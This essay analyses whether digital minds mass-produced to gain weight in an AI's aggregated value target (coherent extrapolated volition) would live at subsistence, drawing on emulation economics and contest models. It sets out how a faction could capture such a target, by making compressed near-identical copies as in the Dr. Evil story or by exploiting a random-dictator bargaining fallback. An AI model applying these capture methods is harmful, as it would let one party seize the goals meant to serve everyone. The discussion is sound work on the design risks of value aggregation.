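# Would digital minds made in bulk to influence a shared value target live at subsistence?

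## What is an aggregated value target, and how could new minds shift it?

An aggregated value target is a goal that an artificial intelligence pursues on behalf of many people. Its builders derive the goal by using some rule to combine those people's wishes. The idea comes from work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such a system could reshape the world, so its builders would have to choose what it tries to achieve, and it is hard to see why their own preferences should decide this for everyone else.

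Every such rule must specify whose wishes count. If only biological humans count, that group changes slowly, because people take years to raise. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, and we assume here that it has interests that matter morally. Digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could pay for the hardware. If the rule counted them, anyone with enough hardware could shift the target by making more. To work out whether a race to do so would leave those minds living on the bare minimum, we have to start with how the best-known proposal counts people.

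### Why not write down a list of values?

That proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

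The obvious alternative is a short list of moral principles. Yudkowsky objects that human motivation has hundreds of components, which he writes as terms in a sum, though he concedes that human psychology does not really work like that. Even if the programmers transferred ten principles perfectly, they would cover only ten of the terms, and the AI would disregard the rest. For example, it might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. A longer list does not fully solve the problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, cites the philosopher William Frankena's catalogue of things good in themselves, which starts with life, consciousness and activity and runs to dozens of items, but still leaves things out.

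A list of values also locks in the morality of whoever wrote it. The Arbital entry suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their values directly, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky gives a more recent example, the segregated buses of twentieth-century America, and expects that some ordinary practice today will look as bad to later generations. The programmers cannot know which practice that will be, so they can only try to build a system that would find out.

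Yudkowsky also has political reasons. He holds that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. Arbital compares the situation to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that weighs the evidence properly. Similarly, people who disagree about what is good might agree on a procedure for working it out, at least while nobody knows what result it will give.

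### The steps of CEV

The procedure has the four steps below. Their wording follows the Arbital entry, and the stories about a man named Fred come from the 2004 essay.

1. More knowledge. The AI works out what each person would want if that person knew everything the AI knows. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters here Fred wants box B.
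2. More argument. The AI asks what people would want if they could think as fast as it does and had considered all the arguments. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler scheme.
3. More self-knowledge and self-control. Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI can see that Fred in fact hates Steve, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that this belief would grow stronger as he matured. A Fred who saw all this would give up the plan.
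4. Agreement. The AI compares these idealized wishes and acts to the extent that most of them coincide. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that. People would probably still differ about pizza toppings, so it leaves pizza alone.

The first three steps are the extrapolation, and the fourth is the coherence. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should model how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody forms their wishes in isolation. If the wishes do not cohere anywhere, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

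In the 2004 essay, coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI is also meant to need less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. But Yudkowsky revised the essay before publishing it and demoted these rules to features that a later version of the system might adopt, because he thought a built-in habit of compromise would make the first version too hard to replace. The essay therefore gives no fixed formula for converting a number of people into an amount of influence.

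Replacement matters because CEV is only a starting procedure, and its first output could be a different procedure with different members. If 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, Yudkowsky considers it "a real possibility" that they would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Anyone who dominated the first round could therefore set the rules for all later rounds.

None of this can be built yet. The Arbital entry describes CEV as far too difficult for a first advanced AI, but as something a project might attempt with its second.

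### Who is in the extrapolation base?

The extrapolation base is the set of minds whose idealized wishes the AI combines. In 2004 Yudkowsky defined it as "humanity's billions as they exist today" and left any extension to chimpanzees for those billions to decide. The Arbital entry limits it to "currently existing humans" and gives them equal weight in its worked examples. A mind or group's weight is its share of influence over the combined target. In the discussion beneath the entry, a critic imagines a rich woman who wants weight to follow present influence and a mother of many who wants weight for future generations, and he doubts that any of these rules is the natural one.

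A target based only on the wishes of living humans could still protect other mammals. If people would on reflection want animals protected, their extrapolated wishes already include that protection, so nothing is lost by leaving the animals out. If people would not want it, adding the animals directly would build in something that may be a mistake. The entry treats the dead and intelligent life elsewhere in the universe in much the same way. The line at "the people who are still alive" is appealing mainly because it is simple. It includes everyone who is part of present politics, and people who cannot bargain over every case could still agree on it.

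The entry includes some people with no political voice, namely very young children, uncontacted tribes and retrievable cryonics patients (people preserved at low temperature after death who might one day be revived). The reasons are that they will be present in the future, that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and that their relatives might take offence.

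It is unclear whether an emulation counts as an existing human under this scheme. An emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a digital mind made by modelling a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The Arbital entry never mentions emulations. It does mention artificial people, in a scenario where 90% of humanity would happily create and hurt them, but as possible victims of other people's votes, and nothing suggests that they have votes themselves.

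The reasons for the boundary support both including and excluding emulations. An emulation would remember a human life, would be around in the future and could complain about being left out. The cryonics patients strengthen the case for inclusion, since they count despite having no brain activity because someone could revive them. A stored scan that someone could start up again seems rather similar, so it might count even if it isn't running, though this reasoning goes beyond the entry. But the boundary's main attraction was its simplicity, and "one person, one share" is no longer simple once a person can exist in a thousand copies.

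The word "currently" needs a date as well. There were about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2004. There are now more than eight billion, and presumably nobody thinks those born since then should be excluded. The natural reading is that "currently" refers to the moment when the AI begins to extrapolate. But one advantage Arbital claims for CEV is that people can agree on it now and bind whoever builds the AI later. Between the agreement and the launch, perhaps for many years, everyone would know how the AI would count, and the base would still be open to new members.

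The counting rule is the set of conditions a mind must meet to be in the base. Incumbents are the minds already in the base. A faction is any person, firm, state or movement that makes new minds to gain weight in the target.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote a very short story about a faction with one member, Dr. Evil. It is set in 2045, when Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute to build the first superintelligence. The institute's AI is in final testing and will begin CEV in a week. Dr. Evil has working brain scanning and emulation, but his emulations run too slowly to help him catch up.

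Then he sees that he may not need to catch up. CEV is supposed to weight all of humanity equally, and surely an upload counts as human. He could upload himself and make a trillion copies.

Dr. Evil has room to store only a few hundred uploads, so he uses compression. A trillion identical copies of a file take up hardly more space than one, because the archive stores the file once and records how many times to repeat it. But CEV might not treat identical compressed copies as separate individuals, so to be safe, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have almost everything in common, so they compress well enough for the whole trillion to just fit, and he waits for the following week.

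The sum is easy to do. With 8 billion incumbents and a trillion copies, all counted equally, humanity's share of the weight is

8 billion ÷ (1,000 billion + 8 billion) ≈ 0.8%.

Dr. Evil has the other 99.2%, but a small fraction of the copies accounts for most of that share. By the same arithmetic, the first 8 billion copies would give him as large a share as the rest of humanity, and the first 72 billion would give him 90%. The last 928 billion add only about nine percentage points.

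A second calculation, also not in the story, shows how little storage each copy gets. If "a few hundred" means 300, the shared part of the archive takes up roughly the space of one upload and the differences fill the rest, so each copy has about one three-billionth of the storage that a full upload needs. Dr. Evil also never has to run a copy again after its single distinguishing experience. He thinks this is the least storage and computation a copy needs to count as a person under the counting rule.

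### Does 99.2% of the weight mean control?

A trillion copies of Dr. Evil would not automatically shift the target toward his aims, because three of the four steps could work against him. If he knew more and understood himself better, he might no longer want to rule anybody, and his copies would add a trillion votes for something harmless. Relying on this would be risky. Some cruel or domineering aims may rest on mistakes, but nothing guarantees that all do, and a faction could deliberately copy people whose aims would survive these steps.

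Readers of the story raised a better objection. If every copy wants to be the ruler himself, Dr. Evil has created a trillion rivals whose wishes cancel out. This is right, but it applies only when each copy wants a prize for itself. Copies reinforce one another when they all want the same state of the world, such as the original's rule or the victory of a religion, and a faction would presumably know to make copies of that kind.

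Coherence also gives the incumbents some protection, since strong wishes can outweigh more numerous ones. But the copies outnumber them by 125 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 in Yudkowsky's illustration. If influence were numbers times strength, each human would have to care 125 times as much as each copy to match the copies' influence. The copies would also cohere unusually well, because they were the same mind a week earlier. The 0.8% is best read as the incumbents' share if every mind counts equally, and it may understate their power to block.

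Under other rules, a faction could shift the target with far fewer minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a parliament of delegates who bargain over what to do. In his original version, if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random as dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this fallback gives leverage to even a few delegates who sincerely want to harm the rest, and the Arbital entry has included his point since 2023. Suppose these delegates are 1% of the total, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Even if every other delegate would create the best outcome for all, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, who would then do better to hand over everything in return for not being hurt. According to the entry, this is more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator fallback. With that fallback,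 a faction facing 8 billion incumbents would have needed about 81 million suitably malicious copies to reach 1%, less than a ten-thousandth of Dr. Evil's trillion.

### Majorities without a villain

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the social effects of emulation, pointed out in a comment on the Dr. Evil story that the underlying problem doesn't require a cartoon villain or the deception of the AI's designers. To the extent that CEV is an idealized form of deliberative democracy, he wrote, emulations with systematically unrepresentative values could rapidly become the majority once the hardware to run them is cheap.

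If everyone copied themselves equally often, the population would grow but the mix of values would stay the same, so copying shifts the target only when it systematically favors some values over others. That is likely, because neither the people willing to be copied thousands of times nor the people employers would most like to copy are likely to be a random sample of humanity. Another reader imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches to test trillions of hypotheses, planning to merge them when one finds the answer. If the AI counts minds before the merge, he holds nearly all the weight. He has cheated nobody, and it is unclear whether the AI should count him once or trillions of times.

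All these minds are hypothetical. Nobody has emulated a human brain or built an AI that extrapolates anyone's volition, and nobody knows whether either is feasible. The argument is that making minds would be a way of gaining power if digital minds were possible, if they had interests that matter, and if a powerful AI took its goal from a base that included them.

This raises the questions of how the new minds would live and how much weight they should have morally. Dr. Evil spent almost nothing on each copy because spending more would not have given him any extra weight. Studies of economies full of emulations predict, for different reasons, that copied workers would earn no more than subsistence, the lowest level of resources at which a mind keeps running. As for the moral question, if the copies are people, ignoring their wishes seems unjust, but someone chose those wishes in advance by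 deciding whom to copy.

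## Why do studies of emulation economies predict subsistence incomes?

The prediction applies an argument about farmland to minds that run on computers. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that a population keeps growing as long as people earn more than they need to live. The supply of farmland doesn't grow with it, so each extra worker adds less food than the last, and wages fall until families can only just replace themselves. Better ploughs raise wages only until the population catches up. This tendency of a population to grow until resources per head fall to subsistence is called Malthusian pressure.

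Malthus's account fits most of history before the Industrial Revolution. Since then, technology has improved faster than population has grown, and wages in industrial countries have risen far above subsistence. But emulations could multiply much faster than people, so population might catch up again, well within a human lifetime.

### The contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to earn at least the minimum income that she thinks makes life worth living. If lawyers earn much more than that, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware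 and repay the loan from its wages.

The same reasoning applies to the second copy and to the thousandth. Each one lowers what lawyers can charge, and she has no reason to stop until the wage reaches her minimum. If even a few emulations are willing to do this and can't conspire to hold back, the wage falls nearly to the lowest that any of them will accept, even if other emulations hate the idea and refuse. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs although the number of lawyers has gone up, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of one person.

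The argument so far only shows wages falling to the least that somebody will accept, which may be well above subsistence. Hanson admits that few productive people today would work for a subsistence wage, so if values stayed fixed, copying would stop before wages fell that far. But he expects values to change, because copying multiplies the people who accept low pay and "value life even when life is hard", and lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. A copy also inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Wages could then keep falling until a further cut would reduce a worker's output so much that it couldn't earn even the lower wage.

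Even then, Hanson doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. He thinks selection would favour lineages that get the best long-term return on their spending, so they would keep any leisure that makes them better workers and give up the rest. Emulations who made copies just because they liked having them would become numerous for a while and then lose out. (That penalty would matter less to a faction that needs its copies only on the day an AI counts them.)

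### What would a copied worker earn?

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson split the wage for any type of job into three parts:

wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

The third part is included because an emulation with no rival could charge far more than its costs. A second emulation will train for the job only if it expects to gain from it.

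Here is an example with invented numbers. Hardware and power for one emulation cost $1,000 a year. Training a lawyer costs $2 million, which the lender recovers over ten years at $200,000 a year, ignoring interest. The extra payoff is $300 a year.

| Trained copies | Hardware | Share of training | Extra payoff | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $200,000 | $300 | $201,300 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $3,300 |
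| 10,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $300 | $1,320 |

A single emulation couldn't compete with a human lawyer who earns $100,000 a year, but spreading the training cost over three copies would let each one work for about $68,000. With 10,000 copies, the training cost per copy is almost zero, and the wage is about a third above the cost of the hardware.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) predicts that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He expects this by the time 1,000 scanned humans have supplied emulations that compete for jobs and there are 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. In the example, that would allow a wage of up to about $4,000. The phrase "near subsistence" thus covers both a worker who earns exactly its running costs and one who earns four times as much and is much better off.

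Some workers might earn enough to pay for hardware during their shifts but not during their rest. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three hours of hardware for every hour of work. A copy that starts fresh in the morning and ends after its shift needs only one, and io9 quotes Hanson as expecting most workers to be such copies because the saving is so large. With the invented numbers, a year's worth of shifts would cost $333 in hardware instead of $1,000. If short-lived copies could do all the work, competition would push pay towards $333, and a permanent worker could no longer afford hardware while it rests. Short-lived copies probably couldn't do all of it, since a copy that ends each evening learns nothing from its tasks.

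### Wages in a growing economy

The lawyer's story covers one profession and leaves out economic growth. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine minds into a standard growth model, in which output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ.

A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Investors buy whichever asset pays best, so once it pays to build machine workers at all, an extra machine worker and an extra ordinary computer must bring in the same return. The wage then works out as

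wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer.

The right-hand side is the cost of renting a computer, because the owner has to recover both the interest and the computer's loss of value. So a machine worker earns exactly the rent on its own hardware, which is the first part of the wage formula above. When computer prices halve every two years, so do wages. The machine worker can still pay its rent, since that has halved too, but a human on the same wage has living costs that don't fall with computer prices.

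In Hanson's model, total output grows quickly, but the number of machine minds grows faster. With parameters that Hanson calls conservative, output doubles every 18 months, compared with every 16 years without machine workers. His equations also imply, though he doesn't work out the figure, that the number of machine minds doubles roughly every ten months. Output per mind therefore halves about every two years.

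### What the prediction assumes

- Copying is quick, cheap and legal.
- Entry is open, so no profession or family of copies can keep rivals out.
- Somebody suitable is willing. It need not be many people, and one reader in an online discussion of Bostrom's work pointed out that egoists who don't identify with their copies might consent with almost no assurances about what happens to them.
- Builders can add hardware quickly, but hardware needs land, energy and materials that they can't expand at the same rate. Without scarce resources of this kind, a larger population need not make each worker less productive.
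- No law, custom or agreement effectively limits how many copies exist.
- Nothing cheaper does the work.

The last assumption now looks the weakest. *The Age of Em* assumes emulations will arrive when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities, and Hanson told io9 that at the pace veteran researchers described, AI would need two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. AI has progressed much faster than that. If other software can do the same work for less, emulations might never earn enough to cover the cost of their hardware, and nobody would copy them as workers. The wage argument would then apply to whatever software does the work, and would matter morally only if that software had interests.

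### Obsolete minds and endless claims

Bostrom describes a similar economy in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18*, he expects employers would often find it convenient to copy an emulation for a task and later switch it off, and that selection might produce workers who are much like slaves but enjoy being so. He also worries that in the long run the minds that earn the most may not be conscious, which would leave an advanced civilization with nobody to benefit from it.

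In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that wages could fall towards machine subsistence if natural resources become scarce and people keep making digital minds until wages only cover the cost of one more. Those wages may be too low for humans or older digital minds to live on.

Older minds are at risk because the wage that keeps the newest mind running is too low for the one before it. In the earlier example, suppose a new edition of the lawyer does 50% more work on the same hardware. Competition lowers the new edition's wage to $1,320. The old edition does two-thirds as much work, so it earns $880 and can't cover its $1,000 hardware bill.

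Humans whose skills go out of date usually have years to adjust, partly because nobody can produce a trained adult replacement overnight. A digital mind's owner could delete it and immediately run a copy of the latest edition. Shulman and Bostrom think this could lead to very large numbers of short lives, even relative to the number of minds alive at any one time. These mature minds would be able to live for a long time, but most would not without a subsidy.

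Shulman and Bostrom say that population growth would make claims on transfer payments "effectively insatiable". Suppose a government guarantees every mind $2,000 a year and a mind costs $1,000 a year to run. Each recipient can then pay for a copy, which is also entitled to $2,000. The number of recipients can keep doubling until the budget runs out, however large it is.

### Would human wages fall too?

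Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, asked what would happen to human workers. He was writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. In the fuller version of his model, output depends on labour, capital and land (W):

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

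The wage is the extra output from one more worker. AGIs add to labour, so if nothing else changed, there would be too many workers for the existing factories and railways, and wages would fall. But AGIs would also help build capital and improve technology, and Barnett thinks wages could stay level or rise for many years. He doubts that this can last, because nobody can invest in more land and technology can't improve forever. Growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once progress slows, adding minds and capital to the same land lowers wages.

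When all workers are human, wages can't stay below human subsistence for long, because workers would starve and employers would have to pay the survivors more. AGIs that run on less energy than a human needs would remove that floor. Humans might still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, but Barnett points out that this work might not pay enough to buy food. He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

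In this model, wages can fall very slowly as labour and capital grow. Barnett doesn't calculate how slowly, but suppose the shares of output going to labour, capital and land are a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If labour alone grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 84%. If capital grows a hundredfold too, they fall by only 37%, which a 59% improvement in technology would offset. Without any change in technology, labour and capital would both have to grow by a factor of 10^20 for wages to fall to a hundredth of their starting level. This assumes that landowners receive 10% of output however scarce land becomes, which is probably too optimistic. Still, land scarcity alone gives no reason to expect wages to crash suddenly.

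Philip Trammell reached a similar view in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Contrary to a common argument, he says people could earn a decent wage even if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the kilowatt-hour would become much more valuable. If doubling all labour and capital doubles output, perfect robot substitutes need not lower wages. Full automation reliably lowers wages if doubling labour and capital less than doubles output and robots are near-perfect substitutes for people. It can also lower them if investors move their capital out of tools for human workers and into production that needs no humans. Barnett commented that these were almost exactly his own conditions and that he finds them fairly plausible.

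Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) objects in *What About The Horses?* that human workers have always competed with perfect substitutes, other humans, and wages still rose because technology and capital grew faster than the supply of labour. This is a fair point about the past, but the supply of labour would grow much faster once employers could copy workers.

More recent work ties human wages to the price of computing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages in an economy with AGI converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources that could do the same work. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that AI agents don't drive wages to zero just because copying them is nearly free, since agents turn computing capital into cognitive work and wages therefore depend on the market for that capital.

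Barnett's critics dispute how low the cost of running one more mind will be by human standards, but none of their arguments implies that a copied worker would earn much more than that cost. If machine minds are expensive to run, a human who can do the same work will earn a high wage. A machine mind will earn the same wage but spend all of it on hardware.

### Minds that own capital

Wages are only one source of income. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. Hanson also finds that income per human can rise rapidly while wages collapse, provided that humans keep a constant share of all capital. Bostrom is gloomier and imagines most humans living in poverty on small savings, surrounded by technology they can't afford. The organiser of the *Superintelligence 18* discussion thought this unlikely unless people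 lost their property or had very many children.

Emulations could own capital too. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, someone who uploads and then declines to make copies could live on investments and become effectively immortal. Such minds would be an exception to the subsistence prediction, but they may be only a small minority. Suppose there are 100 emulations, each with an investment income of $500,000 a year, and each costs $1,000 a year to run. One of them splits its wealth among as many copies as it can support, creating a group of 500 minds with $1,000 each. The other 99 are as rich as before. Total income hasn't changed and the average is over $83,000, but 83% of the minds now live at subsistence.

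A post at Econlib, written after a conversation with Hanson, describes the same pattern on a larger scale: humans consume well above subsistence, while far more numerous machines earn only enough to survive. A large family of copies can also be rich as a group. A million copies with incomes of $1,320 each have a combined income of $1.32 billion. Hanson has pointed out that whether they count as poor depends on whether one counts minds or families. What each copy can spend on its own life matters more to the copies, though that amount alone does not determine whether the life is happy.

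### Could anyone limit the copying?

The subsistence prediction fails if somebody can stop the copying of emulations. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes objected that Hanson had ignored minimum wages, safety laws and limits on reproduction. Hanson replied that any rule raising emulations' wages far above the cost of making them would have to prevent most of them from existing.

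He also thought such a rule would be very hard to enforce. Suppose hardware costs $1 a year for each emulation and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. Someone who needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally. Running 10,000 hidden copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an emulation efficiently, since any place without the rule would attract the work. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

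Hughes agreed that global governance would be necessary but didn't think that was decisive. People evade existing labour laws too, and governments respond by improving enforcement, which better technology could make much cheaper. Hanson's example shows that the temptation to cheat would be strong, but not that cheating would succeed, particularly if a single authority controlled most of the world's computing hardware.

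A reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested giving each family of copies a fixed share of the economy's income, so that a family that makes more copies has to support them from the same share. This would protect families that choose to stay small. But as another reader replied, most minds would belong to the families that choose to be large, and would still be poor.

### Rich people have fewer children

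The best historical evidence against Malthus is that people in rich countries chose to have smaller families even though they could afford more children. If emulations were similarly reluctant to copy themselves, their population might stop growing long before their income fell to subsistence.

Hanson calls Europe's declining populations "a temporary aberration". He argues that the environment has changed too fast for human values to adapt, since a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, and that any group that keeps having large families will eventually outnumber the rest. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. Bostrom (2009) also cites them and notes that they have grown even though many members leave. He thinks Malthus would eventually be right if human living conditions stayed as they are now.

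Conditions won't stay fixed, which weakens the argument as a forecast about humans. If one person in a million belonged to a group that had nine children per family and never lost a member to the outside, the group would need about 230 years to match the rest of the population, even if the rest stayed constant in number. A great deal can change in that time. An emulation that started as one in a million and doubled its copies every day would need 20 days, given enough hardware.

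Copying also differs from having children in who pays and who profits. Parents pay most of the cost of raising a child and usually recover little of it, so family size depends largely on how many children they want. A lender who pays for a copied worker recovers the money from its wages and can look for the emulation most willing to be copied. Low birth rates among rich humans are therefore weak evidence that emulations would stop copying, although they do show that a population can grow rich and stop growing when the people deciding whether to reproduce have no financial reason to do so.

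## Would minds made to add weight also be kept at subsistence?

Hanson's emulations end up near subsistence because they sell their work, and copying continues until an emulated lawyer's fees barely cover the cost of its hardware. A mind made only to add weight sells nothing and lives on whatever its faction gives it. If it ends up just as poor, the reason must be different.

Nobody seems to have treated this question at length. Shulman and Bostrom come close when they suggest that people who could duplicate themselves would want new constitutional rules, so that elections wouldn't go to whoever could afford "the largest number of voting-clones". *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) argues that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.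 It also warns that firms and states may lack the sympathy that parents normally feel, and may make minds whose lives are not good enough. The model below combines these two worries, which the paper doesn't connect. The model is new, and all its numbers are invented.

### The cost of one mind

Suppose a faction pays

c = k + rT + w

for each mind. Here k is the cost of making the copy, r is the cost of running it for a unit of time, and T is how long it must run in order to count. Whatever the faction spends on the mind's wellbeing beyond that minimum is w, which might buy company, pleasant surroundings or a longer life. A mind at subsistence has w = 0.

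A budget of B buys B/c minds. If every mind counts equally, only their number matters, so money spent on w reduces the faction's weight and gets it nothing in return.

Suppose two factions each have a trillion units of money, and there are 8 billion incumbents. The thrifty faction spends 1 unit per mind and makes 1,000 billion minds. The generous faction spends 1.25 units per mind and makes 800 billion. The thrifty faction then has 55.3% of the weight, the generous faction 44.2%, and the incumbents 0.4%. The table shows one faction's share for each combination of choices.

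| | Rival is thrifty | Rival is generous |
|---|---|---|
| Faction is thrifty | 49.8% | 55.3% |
| Faction is generous | 44.2% | 49.8% |

The faction gains between five and six percentage points by being thrifty, whatever its rival does. But if both factions are thrifty, each has the same share as if both had been generous, and there are 2,000 billion minds with no comforts instead of 1,600 billion with some. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

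### How much would the factions spend?

The budgets in that example were fixed. To work out how large they would be, we can use the economist Gordon Tullock's model of people who spend money competing for a prize, such as a government licence, without making the prize more valuable. In the simplest version in his paper *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. We use a standard variation in which a faction gets a share of the weight instead of a chance of winning.

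Let control of the whole target be worth V to each of two factions, which spend x and y. They make x/c and y/c minds. If we leave out the incumbents for now, c cancels and the first faction's share of the weight is x/(x + y). Its net gain is

V × x/(x + y) − x.

Spending one more unit raises the value of a faction's share by V × y/(x + y)², so the faction should keep spending until this gain falls to 1. The factions are alike, so x = y, and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each faction therefore spends V/4.

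This result doesn't depend on the cost of a mind. If engineers halve the cost of copying and running minds, each faction still spends V/4 but makes twice as many minds, and none of the saving goes to wellbeing. Total spending takes up more of the prize as the number of factions grows, from half of V with two factions to 90% with ten.

If only one faction is generous, with costs of 1.25 against its rival's 1, both spend about 0.247V, and the thrifty faction gets 55.6% of the weight. After subtracting spending, the thrifty faction gains 0.309V and the generous one gains 0.198V. Each would have gained 0.25V if their costs had been equal, so a faction that cuts its costs while its rival doesn't increases its net gain by almost a quarter.

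The temptation is greater if a majority gets more than its share. Yudkowsky thinks a large coherent bloc might vote to disenfranchise everyone else. Tullock's model can represent this by raising each faction's number of minds to a power R before working out the shares, with R = 1 for equal counting. With R = 2, two equal factions would together spend as much as the whole prize is worth. If a thrifty and a generous faction spent the same amount, the thrifty one would get 61% of the prize.

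All this assumes that twice as many minds cost twice as much. That may be wrong, because factions in a hurry would bid up the price of hardware. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a different contest, in which the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. Contestants in it use up a larger fraction of the prize when the prize is larger, whereas in Tullock's simple model the fraction stays the same. If hardware costs rose in the same way, a contest over the whole future could be more wasteful than the V/4 result implies.

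### Why would a kind faction skimp?

So far the factions have cared only about weight. But even a faction that cares about the minds it makes has a reason to keep them at subsistence if it believes that the target will decide the whole future. Looking after them better would mean accepting a smaller share of the target, and so less influence over how kind that future is.

Suppose the generous faction faces a thrifty rival. By spending an extra 0.25 units on each mind, it gives 800 billion minds better lives but loses 5.6 points of weight. It expects 10 million billion lives to follow, and thinks each point of weight would improve 1% of them by as much as the extra spending improves the life of one of its own minds. Keeping the 5.6 points would then improve 560,000 billion future lives, or about 700 for each mind it could have treated better now, so if it cares about everyone equally, it will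 forgo the extra spending.

The faction's minds might even agree to live at subsistence. Bostrom and Shulman discuss groups of minds made willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, and minds made to support a cause could well prefer that the faction spend its money on more supporters. The faction can also promise them a good life after the AI has counted them, which costs nothing until then. But how far they can trust that promise depends on how likely the faction is to win, or to have money left if it loses.

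This argument has some good replies. A faction might refuse to treat anyone this way, whatever the benefits to others. Refusing would not be disastrous for the faction, since it would still have 44% of the weight in the example. The calculation also assumes that influence over the future grows in proportion to weight, and the coherence step in CEV gives some reason to doubt that.

More importantly, V depends on how much the factions disagree, because it measures how much better each faction thinks its own target would be than the one it would otherwise get. If both factions want digital minds to flourish and differ only over details, neither loses much when the other wins, so neither should spend much. Similarly, Dickson et al. (2022) point out in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* that contestants spend more on a prize when they overvalue it and less when they undervalue it.

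They also find that spending depends on how quickly contestants become satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans received only 0.01% of all resources, this could be at least 90% as good for ordinary human purposes as receiving everything, because a civilization with digital minds would be so rich. Their example concerns resources, not weight, but a faction with such modest wants would have little reason to fight for a larger share. The race would be fiercest between factions whose aims conflict and have no natural limit, such as two religions that each want to fill the galaxy with believers.

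### Are these minds poor for the same reason as copied workers?

Malthusian pressure takes time to lower wages. The first copies of Hanson's contract lawyer earn a great deal, and wages fall to near subsistence only once there are many copies. A mind made to add weight can live at subsistence even if it is the first, because its faction had no reason to spend more on it.

Labourers in parts of Europe earned more after the Black Death because there was more land for each survivor. But if half the minds in a faction's data centre disappeared, the others would gain nothing, because the faction would use the spare hardware to replace the missing ones.

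So the poverty comes from cost-cutting and is not strictly Malthusian. In both cases, though, cheaper living leads to more minds rather than better lives. A better plough makes Malthus's families better off for a while, but these minds need not get even a temporary gain, because the faction decides at the same time how many to make and what each will have.

Minds made for weight are also worse off than copied workers because their faction has less reason to give them leisure. Hanson expects successful workers to keep whatever leisure makes them more productive, but a mind made for weight produces nothing. Its faction would let it rest or see friends only if it would otherwise break down and stop counting toward the target.

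However, thrift spreads less than it does in a labour market. An emulation who insists on twice the going wage gets no work, but a generous faction loses only some of its weight. If generous factions held 90% of the money and spent 1.25 units per mind, only 12% of the new minds would live at subsistence. In Hanson's argument, a few willing lawyers are enough to bring down every lawyer's wage, but most minds made to add weight would live at subsistence only if thrifty factions had a large part of the money.

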